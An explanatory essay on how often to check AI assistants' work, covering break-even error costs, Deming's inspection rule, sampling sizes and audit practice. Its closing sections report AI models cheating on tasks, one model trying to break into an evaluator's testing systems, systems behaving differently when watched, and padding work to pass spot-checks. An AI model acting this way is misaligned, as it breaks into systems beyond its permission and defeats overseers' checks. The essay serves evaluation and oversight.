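Both experiments predate GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show how much time current agents save. The developers' misjudgment in the first experiment is more likely to remain relevant. Even after finishing the work, they misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. An analyst who wants to know whether delegation saves her time should therefore time some briefs with and without it, including the minutes she spends on instructions and repairs.

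### The price of an error

A clock alone can still mislead her, because the fastest way to handle a draft is to send it out unread. To compare two ways of working, she also needs to know how many more errors one of them lets through. Lijo combines the two measurements into a break-even price:

break-even price of an error = minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

If an escaped error causes a smaller loss than this, the faster method is better. Otherwise it is worse.

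Delegating without checks saves the analyst 84 minutes per brief compared with writing it herself, but lets through three more errors per 100 briefs. The two options break even if each escaped error loses her 84/0.03, or 2,800, minutes. An escaped error loses her only 600, so unchecked delegation is better than manual work. Compared with delegating and checking for 8.9 minutes, however, unchecked delegation saves only 9.3 minutes per brief and lets through about 4.2 more errors per 100 briefs. The break-even loss is now about 224 minutes per error, well below 600, so she should check. If she had compared unchecked delegation only with manual work, she would have chosen to delegate without checking.

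Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment on management consultants that shows how low the price can be. They deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Lijo calculates the break-even prices from the published results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) | Break-even price of a wrong answer (minutes) |
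|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 49 |
| GPT-4 with an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 | 47 |

Using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if a wrong answer caused a loss of less than about 48 minutes. Redoing the task without AI takes almost 38 minutes, so a firm could benefit from using GPT-4 if it caught wrong answers almost immediately, but probably not if a client had already acted on one.

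The consultants who got an introduction to prompting worked faster than those who got only GPT-4, but they were wrong more often, so the introduction doesn't seem to have made them better at spotting the model's mistakes.

The participants may have accepted so many wrong answers because they over-trusted GPT-4. But Lijo points out that people who knew its error rate might also have checked very little, since a wrong answer in an experiment does them little harm. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some participants the error rate or raising the stakes for some of them.

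Consultants who used GPT-4, a model now long out of date, took 25% less time and did better work on tasks that suited it. But in a study of physicians that Lijo includes in the same comparison, those with AI spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. The analyst therefore has to work out how much time AI saves or adds for each kind of task.

### When the worker gains and the employer loses

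A worker who bears only part of the loss from an error may check too little, and may also delegate work her employer would rather she did by hand. The model that Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers both problems.

They illustrate it with a set of invented numbers, in arbitrary units of value:

- The worker does the task correctly 75% of the time, and the AI 65%.
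- A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs her 6, so she has 14 at stake. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, so it has 26 at stake.
- Doing the task by hand costs the worker 5(1 − β) in effort, where β is her efficiency. The employer bears 30% of any effort she makes.
- If she puts effort e into checking, between 0 and 1, it costs her e. She detects an AI error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2αe), where α is her skill at checking. If she detects one, she redoes the task by hand.

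A weak checker of moderate efficiency, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand, so doing it herself is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 to her. Even if she checks as hard as she can, she finds only one AI error in six.

| Option | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegate, no check | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate, check as hard as possible | 2.6 | 5.7 |

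She delegates without checking and gains 1.1, while her employer loses 1.85. This result doesn't require bias, laziness or over-trust. She knows that the AI fails more often than she does, but she loses 1.4 on average from the extra failures (10% of 14) and saves 2.5 in effort. Her employer loses 2.6 from the same extra failures, and its share of the saved effort is only 0.75.

Both the worker and her employer benefit when she is a strong checker. With α = 1 and the same efficiency, she puts in about two-thirds of the maximum effort and catches 58% of the AI's errors. Delegation is worth 4.0 to her and 8.5 to her employer. At this efficiency, the employer gains from the AI only if α is above about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker checks, but not well enough to make up for the AI's lower accuracy.

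With the same numbers, a small difference in efficiency can switch a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything unchecked. Suppose two workers are equally weak checkers, with α = 0.1, but differ slightly in efficiency. The one with β = 0.73 does every task by hand, which is worth 7.1 to the employer. The one with β = 0.71 finds manual work slightly more tiring, so she delegates everything unchecked, which is worth 4.9. The switch is abrupt because a worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so her best share is always all or nothing. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty to the payoff that rises steeply as she delegates more, she sometimes delegated only part of the work and the transition became smoother, but some workers still delegated too much.

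A better AI can cause the same switch. A weak checker with β = 0.8 does the work by hand if the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If its success rate rises to 70%, she delegates everything without checking, and the value to her employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2. An employer who saw only the AI's benchmark scores would expect the upgrade to help.

Employers can respond in several ways, but some do little for the weakest checkers. To make the worker with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5 go back to manual work, her employer would have to raise her stake in the outcome from 14 to about 25, almost as much as its own. It could instead pay her for checking, if it can observe how much she does. But each unit of checking effort returns at most 0.56 to her and costs her 1, so the small reward that Huang and colleagues try, 0.2 per unit, wouldn't be enough to make her start. Even if a larger reward were enough, the employer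 would get less from her best checking than from her manual work. It would do better to teach her to check or to keep her from using the AI for this kind of task.

These figures depend on the invented inputs, and there is little data yet to replace those inputs. Huang and colleagues show how an employer could estimate them, using records of one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician got 44.7% of cases entirely right alone and 39.5% with AI, which took about two-thirds as long. Like the consultants, the clinician was faster but less accurate with AI, though the difference in accuracy was only two of 38 cases.

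## Why check some outputs instead of all or none?

The argument for checking either all outputs or none is valid, but it rests on assumptions that someone working with an AI assistant can rarely make. The argument is that if a check is worth making on one of 100 briefs of the same kind, it is worth making on all of them, and otherwise it is worth making on none, so spot-checking is never the best policy.

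### The all-or-none result

Suppose the analyst checks a random fraction f of her briefs. In the notation used so far, the average total per brief is:

q·c + f · [V − q·s·(c − R)]

The bracket doesn't contain f, so the total changes linearly as f goes from 0 to 1 and is lowest at one end. She should check everything if the error rate is above break-even, where the bracket is negative, and nothing if it is below. At an error rate of 5%, for example, fully checking every brief lowers the total from 30 minutes to 24.7, and checking half of them saves half as much. The same holds for shorter checks, so if 8.9 minutes is best for one brief, it is best for all of them.

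In *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a rule for when a manufacturer should inspect the parts it buys. Inspecting a part costs k₁. If a defective part gets into a product, repairing and retesting the product costs k₂. The manufacturer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k₁/k₂, and none if it is below.

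One of his clients made televisions and tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only one or two in 10,000 were defective, and replacing one later cost $30, so testing made sense only if more than one in 100 was defective. The tests wasted almost 30 cents per circuit. Each television had 60 circuits, so the waste came to nearly 10% of its manufacturing cost.

In another example, a bank spent 25 cents to review a transaction and $500 to correct an error later, so the break-even error rate was one in 2,000. The department made at least one error per 1,000 transactions, so Deming recommended checking everything. But he also remarked that reviewers of such work may find only half the errors. That would double the break-even rate to one in 1,000, and if the department made exactly one error per 1,000 transactions, checking everything would only cover its cost.

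Under Deming's conditions, it doesn't help the analyst to check a few briefs and use the results to decide whether to check the rest. If errors are independent and she already knows the error rate, she learns nothing about the remaining briefs from a sample. Whether the sample contains 17 errors or none, the rest of the batch will have the same number of errors on average. Deming cites a 1943 paper by Alexander Mood for this, and points out that tossing a coin would be cheaper than sampling and just as informative.

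Statisticians have since extended the all-or-none result to a much wider class of plans and to reviewers who make mistakes. If these mistakes are also independent, a check still has the same value for every brief, whatever the analyst has already found.

The result therefore depends on several assumptions: she knows the error rate, it is stable, all the briefs carry the same risk and stakes, every check takes her the same effort, errors are independent, and whoever produces the briefs doesn't respond to being checked. If any of these fails, checking some of the briefs can be the best policy.

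### An unknown error rate

Suppose the analyst has 1,000 briefs from a new assistant whose error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that she can only make full checks, that these find every error, and that repairs take no time. The break-even error rate is then 24/600, or 4%.

Checking everything takes 24,000 minutes. If she checks nothing, she loses 6,000 minutes at a 1% error rate and 60,000 at 10%, or 33,000 on average. If these were her only options, she should check everything.

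But she could check 40 briefs first, which takes 960 minutes. If at most one is wrong, she sends out the other 960 briefs unread. Otherwise, she checks them all. With an error rate of 1%, she stops after the first 40 about 94% of the time. With an error rate of 10%, she stops only 8% of the time. Her average total is about 17,300 minutes, 6,700 less than if she checked everything.

| Briefs checked first | Stop if at most this many are wrong | Average total (minutes) |
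|---|---|---|
| None, and none later | – | 33,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 22,200 |
| 20 | 0 | 18,900 |
| 40 | 1 | 17,300 |
| 100 | 3 | 16,200 |
| 200 | 7 | 16,800 |
| All | – | 24,000 |

If she knew the exact error rate without checking anything, her average total would be 15,000 minutes. The first 40 checks therefore give her about three-quarters of the benefit of knowing it. The next 60 save only about 1,100 more minutes, and after that, extra checks soon take more time than they save.

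The saving depends on her acting on what she finds. If she checked 40 briefs and sent out the rest whatever the result, her average total would be about 32,600 minutes, hardly better than checking nothing. The saving also depends on her uncertainty about the error rate. If she knew the rate was exactly 5.5%, which is its average, she should check everything, and a sample would be worthless.

A sample is worth more when she can apply what she learns from it to more of the remaining work. The best sample saves her about 33% of the cost of checking everything if she has 1,000 briefs, but only about 18% if she has 100.

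Deming's practical objection to any plan like this is that nobody knows in advance how much inspection it will require. About half the time, the analyst would have to check all 1,000 briefs, which takes 400 hours. If she has promised them to a client by Friday, she may well send them out unread, whatever the sample contained.

### A changing error rate

An assistant's past error rate is a poor guide if the developer updates the model, or if the analyst moves from large companies to small ones whose accounts are harder to find. Deming calls it a state of chaos when quality swings unpredictably above and below the break-even rate. In that state, the analyst can learn about the rest of a batch by checking a sample from it.

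For this situation he recommends rules that Joyce Orsini developed in her doctoral thesis. Under these rules, an inspector checks every item if k₂ is at least 1,000 times k₁, and none if k₂ is less than ten times k₁. In between, the inspector tests 200 items from each batch, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and inspects the rest if any are bad.

The analyst's ratio is 25, so she would check 200 briefs. In the 1,000-brief example, this would take her about 23,000 minutes on average, barely less than checking everything. Even an assistant with a 1% error rate makes about two errors in 200 briefs, so she would check the whole batch 87% of the time. Orsini's rules are easy to remember, but a single cutoff for every ratio between 10 and 1,000 is much too strict near the lower end.

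A few regular checks can also be worthwhile when the error rate is well below break-even. Suppose the analyst gets 100 briefs a week from an assistant with a 1% error rate, and an update raises the rate to 10%. Each week she doesn't notice, she loses 60 hours more than if she had checked everything. Checking five briefs a week takes two hours, so noticing a week late wastes as much time as 30 weeks of these checks take. With five checks, she has a 41% chance of finding at least one error at the 10% rate and about a 5% chance at the 1% rate, so a single error is a reason to check more briefs but doesn't prove that the assistant has got worse.

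Deming agrees that a manufacturer should never be without information. Even when his rule is not to inspect, he wants someone to look at incoming material, perhaps skipping some batches, and compare it with the supplier's records. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) likewise warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. In practice, even the all-or-none rule involves some spot-checking.

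Spot-checking detects changes in reliability, but it does little to keep rare errors out of the finished work. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a supplier who has delivered three defective parts in the last million. The next batch of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Testing 260 of them and finding no defects raises that chance only to 99.7%. But a single defective part would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong at the factory. An assistant that errs in one brief in 100 is far less reliable than this supplier, so one error from it is much weaker evidence of a change.

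### The dispute over Deming's rule

Deming meant his rule as an attack on the sampling plans that were standard in industry, and he included his own textbooks in the criticism. A buyer using Military Standard 105D, for example, chose a quality level and looked up how many items to test, without entering any cost figures. Deming thought buyers who did this were solving the wrong problem.

Deming's own example overstates the damage, however. An assembly costs $24 to test and $780 to repair later, and 2% are defective. Because this is below the break-even rate of 3.1%, the buyer should test none and expect to lose $15.60 per assembly. Deming says that following the military standard would double this loss, but by his own formula, even testing every assembly would cost only about $24 each, or 54% more.

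Papadakis, who supervised quality and inspection technology in manufacturing, is one defender of the rule. He examined several factory cases and found that practice matched the rule, and that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. But he stressed that someone must monitor the process continuously and keep out any batch made while it was unstable. Deming hoped manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of Papadakis's cases this hadn't happened after a long time. Baudin calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but finds the cost of accepting a defective part hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

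The statisticians who restricted the rule showed, without disputing its proof, that other policies can be better if costs don't simply add up item by item or if inspecting one item gives information about others. Deming had already conceded much of this. He warned that "no inspection" is not a rule for people in ignorance, and near the break-even rate he preferred to inspect everything because it was the fastest way to gather information.

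The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how often a buyer is in the situation the proof describes. A factory that has charted the same part from the same supplier for years may well be in that situation. An analyst who started using an assistant last month isn't, so the critics' arguments are more useful to her.

### Briefs that differ

Suppose 20 of the analyst's 100 briefs are about small private companies, and the assistant errs in 12% of those but only 2% of the others. The average error rate is 4%, just under the break-even rate of 4.1% for a full check. If she treats all the briefs alike, she should check none, and her expected loss is 2,400 minutes. If she checks only the 20 risky ones, her expected total loss falls to about 1,480 minutes.

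The all-or-none result still holds for each kind of brief separately, so she checks all of one kind and none of the other. The same happens when the stakes differ, for instance if some briefs go to a court and others are only kept on file. Either way, she has to be able to tell the two kinds apart before she checks them.

Deming applies the same reasoning to a product with many parts. If a failure costs K, and part i is defective with probability pᵢ and costs kᵢ to inspect, the manufacturer should inspect each part for which K·pᵢ is greater than kᵢ. Similarly, someone checking a brief could spend a minute comparing each figure with a filing and skip the company's address.

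Deming also warns that small risks add up. If a welder makes one bad weld in 2,100, which he considers marvellous performance, a car boot with 70 welds leaks one time in 30. If each claim in a 70-claim brief had a 1 in 2,100 chance of being wrong, about 3% of such briefs would contain an error.

### Attention that gets more expensive

The straight line also bends if each check takes more from the analyst than the last. She gets tired, and the more she checks, the more valuable the other work she has to put off. Suppose her first full check of the day takes 24 minutes and each further one takes half a minute longer. At an error rate of 5%, a full check saves about 29 minutes, not counting the time it takes. She should therefore check 11 briefs and send out the rest unchecked, even if they are all equally risky. She also reaches a limit if her checks take the same time but find fewer errors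 as the day goes on.

Checking can also take less effort per brief as she checks more of them. If ten briefs rely on the same long filing, most of the effort may go into reading it, and after that she can check each brief quickly. She should then usually check either all ten or none.

### Errors that come in groups

Errors can cluster across briefs as well as within one. In an extreme case, briefs come in groups of ten that share a source. In 5% of groups the assistant misreads the source and gets all ten wrong, while the other groups contain no errors. The analyst knows that the error rate is 5% and stable. Ignoring repairs, checking nothing loses her 300 minutes per group on average, and checking everything takes 240. Checking one brief from each group takes 24 minutes and reveals every error. Real errors rarely cluster this perfectly, but the more often they occur together, the more she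 learns from each check.

Occasionally, a defect in a sample shows that the rest of the batch is sound. Deming describes a case from the statistician I. D. Hill in which 20 machines make the same item, one of them makes only defective items, and each batch contains one item from each machine. Every batch then contains exactly one defective item, so a buyer who finds it knows that the other 19 are sound. The usual rule, to inspect the rest of a batch when the sample is bad, would be backwards here. Something similar could happen if 20 AI agents share a job and one of them has faulty instructions.

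### Producers who respond to checks

Finally, checking can change how the work is done. Suppose a freelancer who writes briefs can save an hour by not opening the sources, but would lose future work worth 20 hours if caught. If a check detects the shortcut 80% of the time, the freelancer gains from it on average only if the chance of a check is below 1/(0.8 × 20), or 6.25%. Without any checks, the freelancer is tempted to take the shortcut, but checking one brief in 15 is enough to remove that temptation, and checking all of them adds little.

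This works only if the freelancer can't predict which briefs the client will check. Otherwise, the freelancer has an incentive to do only those briefs properly.

The same logic applies to firms. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that a supplier that wants to avoid rejected batches has a reason to send better ones. *Acceptance sampling, imperfect production, and the optimality of zero defects* (1997) models a supplier that responds to the buyer's sampling policy by choosing the quality level that minimises its own expected cost.

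*Monitoring Corruption* (Benjamin Olken, 2007) provides field evidence that audits deter people. In an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, measured against engineers' independent estimates of what the roads had cost. The experiment compared those two rates, so it doesn't show how well an intermediate rate, such as 20%, would work.

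Deming feared that sampling could have the opposite effect. A buyer who accepts up to 3% defective items is telling the supplier that three bad ones in every 100 are fine, and the supplier will supply them. A producer who knows the tolerable error rate can treat it as a target.

A failed check has no consequences for an AI model that nobody retrains. If the analyst catches an error on Monday, the same model will write Tuesday's briefs with the same error rate unless she changes its instructions. Telling the model that someone may check its work might change what it writes, but the effect would be the same if nobody ever checked.

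Checks can change the assistant's later behaviour if the developer uses the results to retrain the model. This differs from deterring a freelancer, because training reinforces whatever passes the check. If reviewers regularly miss a certain kind of error, retraining on their verdicts could make that error more common, and checking more briefs in the same way wouldn't help.

Checks can also put pressure on the company that sells the model. If the analyst's firm would switch to a rival after finding too many errors, the company has a reason to reduce them. A single customer who checks 40 briefs is unlikely to have much influence, but many customers who measure error rates and act on them might. The analyst would benefit only when the company released a better model, so this pressure gives her little reason to check more of this week's briefs.

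## How many clean checks justify trusting the rest?

Suppose the analyst checks some randomly chosen briefs from a new assistant and finds no errors. She wants to know how high the error rate could still be.

Let p be an error rate she would like to rule out. If the assistant erred that often, each brief she drew would be sound with probability 1 − p, and n briefs would all be sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, she can rule out p with 95% confidence if a clean sample would turn up at most 5% of the time at that rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

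n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Hours at 24 minutes per check | Checks needed if one finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 24 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 120 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,198 | 4,742 |

For low error rates, n is close to 3/p. By this "rule of three", the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n clean checks. The approximation doesn't work for very small samples, but the full formula does. It shows that one clean check rules out only error rates above 95%.

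The analyst can stop checking altogether if the error rate is below 0.85%, the value of q† in her case. Lijo calculates that she needs 352 clean briefs to establish this. Checking them at 24 minutes each would take her 141 hours.

An assistant needs an error rate far below p to pass such a test reliably. If its true error rate is 1%, 59 checks come back clean only 55% of the time. If she finds an error, the assistant's error rate may still be well below her limit.

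### Why the size of the pile hardly matters

The formula doesn't include the number of briefs in the pile. If 5% are faulty, each random draw has a 5% chance of hitting a faulty one, whether the pile holds a thousand briefs or a million. In a small pile, each sound brief she removes slightly raises the share of faulty ones among the rest, so she needs fewer checks. To rule out a 5% error rate, she needs to check 45 briefs from a pile of 100, 57 from 1,000 and 59 from 10,000 or more.

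Financial auditors work on the same principle. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, lists population size as having "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small".

A rule such as "check 10%" therefore works poorly. For 100 briefs, it requires ten checks, which rule out only error rates of 25% or more. For 100,000, it requires 10,000 checks, far more than most users need.

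The size of the pile matters a lot if the analyst wants no errors. If a pile of 100 briefs contains one faulty brief, she has to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

All these numbers assume a random sample. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms and found that five let auditors pick items haphazardly, meaning by hand but without a deliberate pattern. Some evidence suggests that people struggle to do this without bias. A spreadsheet can draw a random sample in seconds.

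### If one check finds an error

If the analyst finds one faulty brief among the 59, her best estimate of the error rate is only 1.7%, but the highest rate she can't rule out rises from 5% to 7.8%. If she had planned from the start to allow one error, she would have needed 93 checks to rule out rates above 5%.

She can't just check 34 more briefs to reach 93, because that gives the assistant a second chance to pass. An assistant with a 5% error rate would then pass 7.5% of the time. If she instead checks another 59 and accepts only if all are clean, that same assistant would pass 5.6% of the time, which is close to her standard. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let auditors double the sample this way. Another usually doesn't, because it expects a larger sample to turn up more errors.

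### If the checks miss errors

With a detection rate of s, the chance that a random check finds an error is s·p, so the formula becomes:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s·p)

To rule out an error rate of 1%, she needs 373 clean checks if she catches 80% of errors, and 598 if she catches half. She can estimate her catch rate, s, by having a colleague plant errors.

By this formula, many quick checks take less total time than fewer thorough ones, provided the quick checks' catch rate holds for every kind of error that matters. If a five-minute check catches 63% of errors, as the exponential formula implies for her briefs, she needs 473 of them to rule out a 1% error rate, which takes 39 hours, compared with 120 for full checks. But if a five-minute check never catches a misleading comparison, s is zero for that kind of error, and clean quick checks give no evidence about how common it is, no matter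 how many she does.

The reviewer's standard can also be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork and found that one answer key misclassified a client. The key marked two models wrong for giving the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. The data passed every automated check, and the error was noticed only because a result looked implausible.

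### What a prior belief changes

The chance that the error rate is below p depends partly on what the analyst believed before she started, so "95% confidence" doesn't mean that this chance is 95%.

Take the assistant whose error rate is either 1% or 10%. A clean brief is slightly more likely at 1%, so each one multiplies the odds of the 10% rate by 0.90/0.99. Suppose she has checked 20 briefs and all were clean:

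| Chance of a 10% error rate before checking | Chance after 20 clean briefs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.6% |

The same 20 briefs could reasonably satisfy one user and leave another unconvinced, depending on what each believed about the error rate beforehand. A user who considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would need 58 clean briefs to be 95% sure that the rate was below 5%, which is almost the same number as the confidence formula gives.

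She may not need to be 95% sure. With 1,000 briefs to process, she did well by checking 40 and accepting the rest if at most one was wrong, although even 40 clean briefs would rule out only error rates above 7.2% at 95% confidence. Requiring that confidence makes sense if she has promised a client a maximum error rate, or if she has little basis for a prior belief about the error rate.

### How auditors handle the problem

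An auditor who tests a company's invoices faces the same problem as the analyst, except that the errors are amounts of money. Under AS 2315, she first sets the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. She then has to consider sampling risk and nonsampling risk.

The PCAOB distinguishes two ways an unrepresentative sample can mislead an auditor. It can make a correct account look wrong, but the auditor will then do extra work and ordinarily discover that the account is fine. It can also make a wrong account look correct, which leaves the error in place, so the sample size mainly has to limit this second risk.

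For tests of whether staff follow a procedure, such as getting approval before a payment, the standard's example uses a tolerable violation rate of 5% and a sample of 60. The auditor may accept the result if she finds no violations, but probably shouldn't if she finds two or more. The example doesn't cover finding exactly one. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one violation 19% of the time, so accepting a result with one violation would be fairly lenient.

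Auditors can also take prior evidence into account. Suppose an auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing a large misstatement overall. If the company's own controls would miss it half the time, and her other tests would miss it 30% of the time, she can accept a 0.05/(0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, risk that the sample misses it too. At a tolerable error rate of 5%, the zero-error formula gives 22 items instead of 59. The firms in the survey used confidence levels as low as 30% for some tests of account balances, which would take only seven items.

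The analyst could reduce her own sample in the same way if software had already compared every figure with the filings. But multiplying the risks assumes that the checks fail independently. If the software and the analyst both tend to miss misleading wording, a small sample leaves her overconfident.

#### Why they weight items by money

A simple random sample is as likely to include a $100 invoice as a $10,000 one, even though an error in the larger invoice could do far more damage. Auditors therefore examine some items individually, such as any item where an error could exceed the tolerable misstatement on its own. All six firms in the survey require or encourage this.

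Monetary unit sampling is the most common method for the remaining items. It treats every dollar in the account as a separate item, draws dollars at random and checks the invoices they belong to. This makes a $10,000 invoice 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $100 one. If the account holds $1 million and the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, the auditor wants to rule out errors in 5% of the dollars. In the simplest case, where an invoice is either right or entirely wrong, 59 clean draws are enough. The analyst could likewise weight her briefs by the loss an error would cause.

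This method is less likely to select an invoice recorded at too low a value, and it can't select one that was never recorded. The PCAOB suggests looking for missing sales by starting from shipping documents and checking for the matching entries. Similarly, an analyst who wants to find omissions should draw facts from the filings and see whether the briefs mention them.

#### What they do with the errors they find

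Correcting the errors in a sample doesn't correct those in the rest of the account. In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. She has checked a twentieth of the items, so she projects a total overstatement of $60,000. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that its teams sometimes skip this projection because the error in the sample looks small. Likewise, an analyst who checks 50 of 1,000 briefs and fixes the one faulty brief she finds should expect about 19 more among the 950 she sends out unchecked.

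Projecting the errors found in a sample onto the rest can't correct for errors that the auditor overlooked in the sample. The risk of overlooking them is part of nonsampling risk, which the PCAOB says good planning and supervision can make negligible. Its formula for combining risks assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. Someone who reviews AI output on her own has no such supervision, so she should include in the calculation the share of errors she catches.

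### Inside one long document

The analyst may also spot-check the claims in a single document. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, two of them false, and she checks ten at random. The chance that she misses both is:

(90 × 89) / (100 × 99) = 81%

Suppose a user checks 10 randomly chosen claims out of 100 that an assistant made, and two of the 100 are false. Even if she recognizes every false claim she checks, she has an 81% chance of finding neither. If she overlooks one in five of the false claims she checks, that chance rises to 85%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, she would have to check 78 claims, even if she overlooked none.

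Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied how much trust a document deserves after it passes such a check. Let g be the chance, before checking, that it contains no false claims, and m the chance that a flawed document passes. A flawless document always passes, so the chance that a document that has passed is flawless is:

g / (g + (1 − g) · m)

If the analyst thought the 100-claim report was equally likely to be flawless or to contain two false claims, ten clean checks would raise her estimate of the chance that it was flawless only from 50% to 55%.

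The table uses the same assumptions for shorter documents. In its second and third columns, the reviewer checks five claims.

| Claims in the document | Chance that a flawed document passes | Chance that a passing document is flawless | Checks needed to raise that chance to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 53 |

If the reviewer checks a fixed number of claims, a document with two errors is more likely to pass when it is longer. A pass is then weaker evidence that the document has no errors. An assistant could therefore make its work more likely to pass by adding true but unnecessary claims. The reviewer can respond by asking for shorter documents or checking more claims in longer ones.

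To test the formula, Bańka and Chudziak assembled artificial documents from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or not. The documents had 10 to 80 claims, and the flawed ones contained one, two or five unsupported claims. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 flawless and 1,000 flawed documents and simulated 20 random spot-checks of each. When a spot-check covered five claims, documents with two unsupported claims passed 22% of the time if they had ten claims and 88% of the time if they had 80, as the formula predicts.

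Checking more claims caught more flawed documents. When five of a document's 80 claims were unsupported, it passed 82% of the time with three checks and 50% with ten. Document length mattered much less when the number of errors grew in proportion to it. If a fifth of the claims in every flawed document were unsupported, the chance that a passing document was flawless fell only from 82% for documents with ten claims to 76% for those with 80.

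The simulation drew claims at random and read off their labels, so every check was perfect and the results could hardly have contradicted the formula. It confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well people check documents that an AI wrote. It also counts all claims equally, whereas a false claim in a real report might be a trivial date or the main conclusion.

### What a clean sample doesn't show

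A clean sample is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one brief in 10,000 contains an error that loses the firm a client, 299 random checks have a 97% chance of missing every such brief. Ruling out that rate would take almost 30,000 clean checks, or about six years of full-time work.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests, in which researchers try to get harmful outputs from a model. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a safer one or a riskier one that produces harm twice as often, and 520 tests find no harm. If the riskier model produces harm in 1% of tests, the chance that the tested model is the riskier one falls from 50% to about 7%. If it does so in 0.1% of tests, the chance falls only to about 44%. A single harmful output would raise it to 61%, so at low rates one failure is stronger evidence than a clean record.

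Improving a test can provide more evidence than running more tests. Kaur considers a test that would elicit harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time but from a safe one only 10%. Passing it once is as informative as about 4,400 clean random tests at the 0.1% rate. Such a test is hard to design for a disaster that nobody has seen.

Some failures also appear only in unusual conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once accidentally gave a model a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. A sample of solvable exercises might never have revealed that the model would do this.

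A good record on one kind of task does not carry over to another. In Ahuja's tests, one model got 92.7% of items right overall but only 31.9% on reconciliation, which meant checking whether an account's balances matched its transactions and, if not, finding the difference. Every model extracted fields from fund documents without error, so a user who had checked only extraction would have had no warning of the reconciliation errors.

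Ahuja also compared a one-off demonstration with a stricter test. Of 72 combinations of model, task and setup, 57 got everything right in one run on one case. Only 32 of those 57 also passed the stricter test, which set standards for accuracy and consistency over repeated runs, genuine citations, and informative confidence ratings.

An update to the assistant can make an old sample of checks obsolete. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on a broad index of ability but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, because it more often left out key facts. The analyst's usual check is poor at catching omissions, so she might not notice such a change.

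Finally, a clean sample can't vouch for unchecked work if the system behaves differently when it expects to be checked.

### How much current models differ

The analyst can't rely on another model's record either. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports further results from the same tracker. The last column shows the chance of seeing no cheating in ten runs, each on a randomly chosen scenario.

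| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance that ten runs look clean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 13% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | under 0.1% |

Ten runs are enough to expose the worst models, but they can't distinguish a model that cheats in 1% of runs from one that cheats in 4%.

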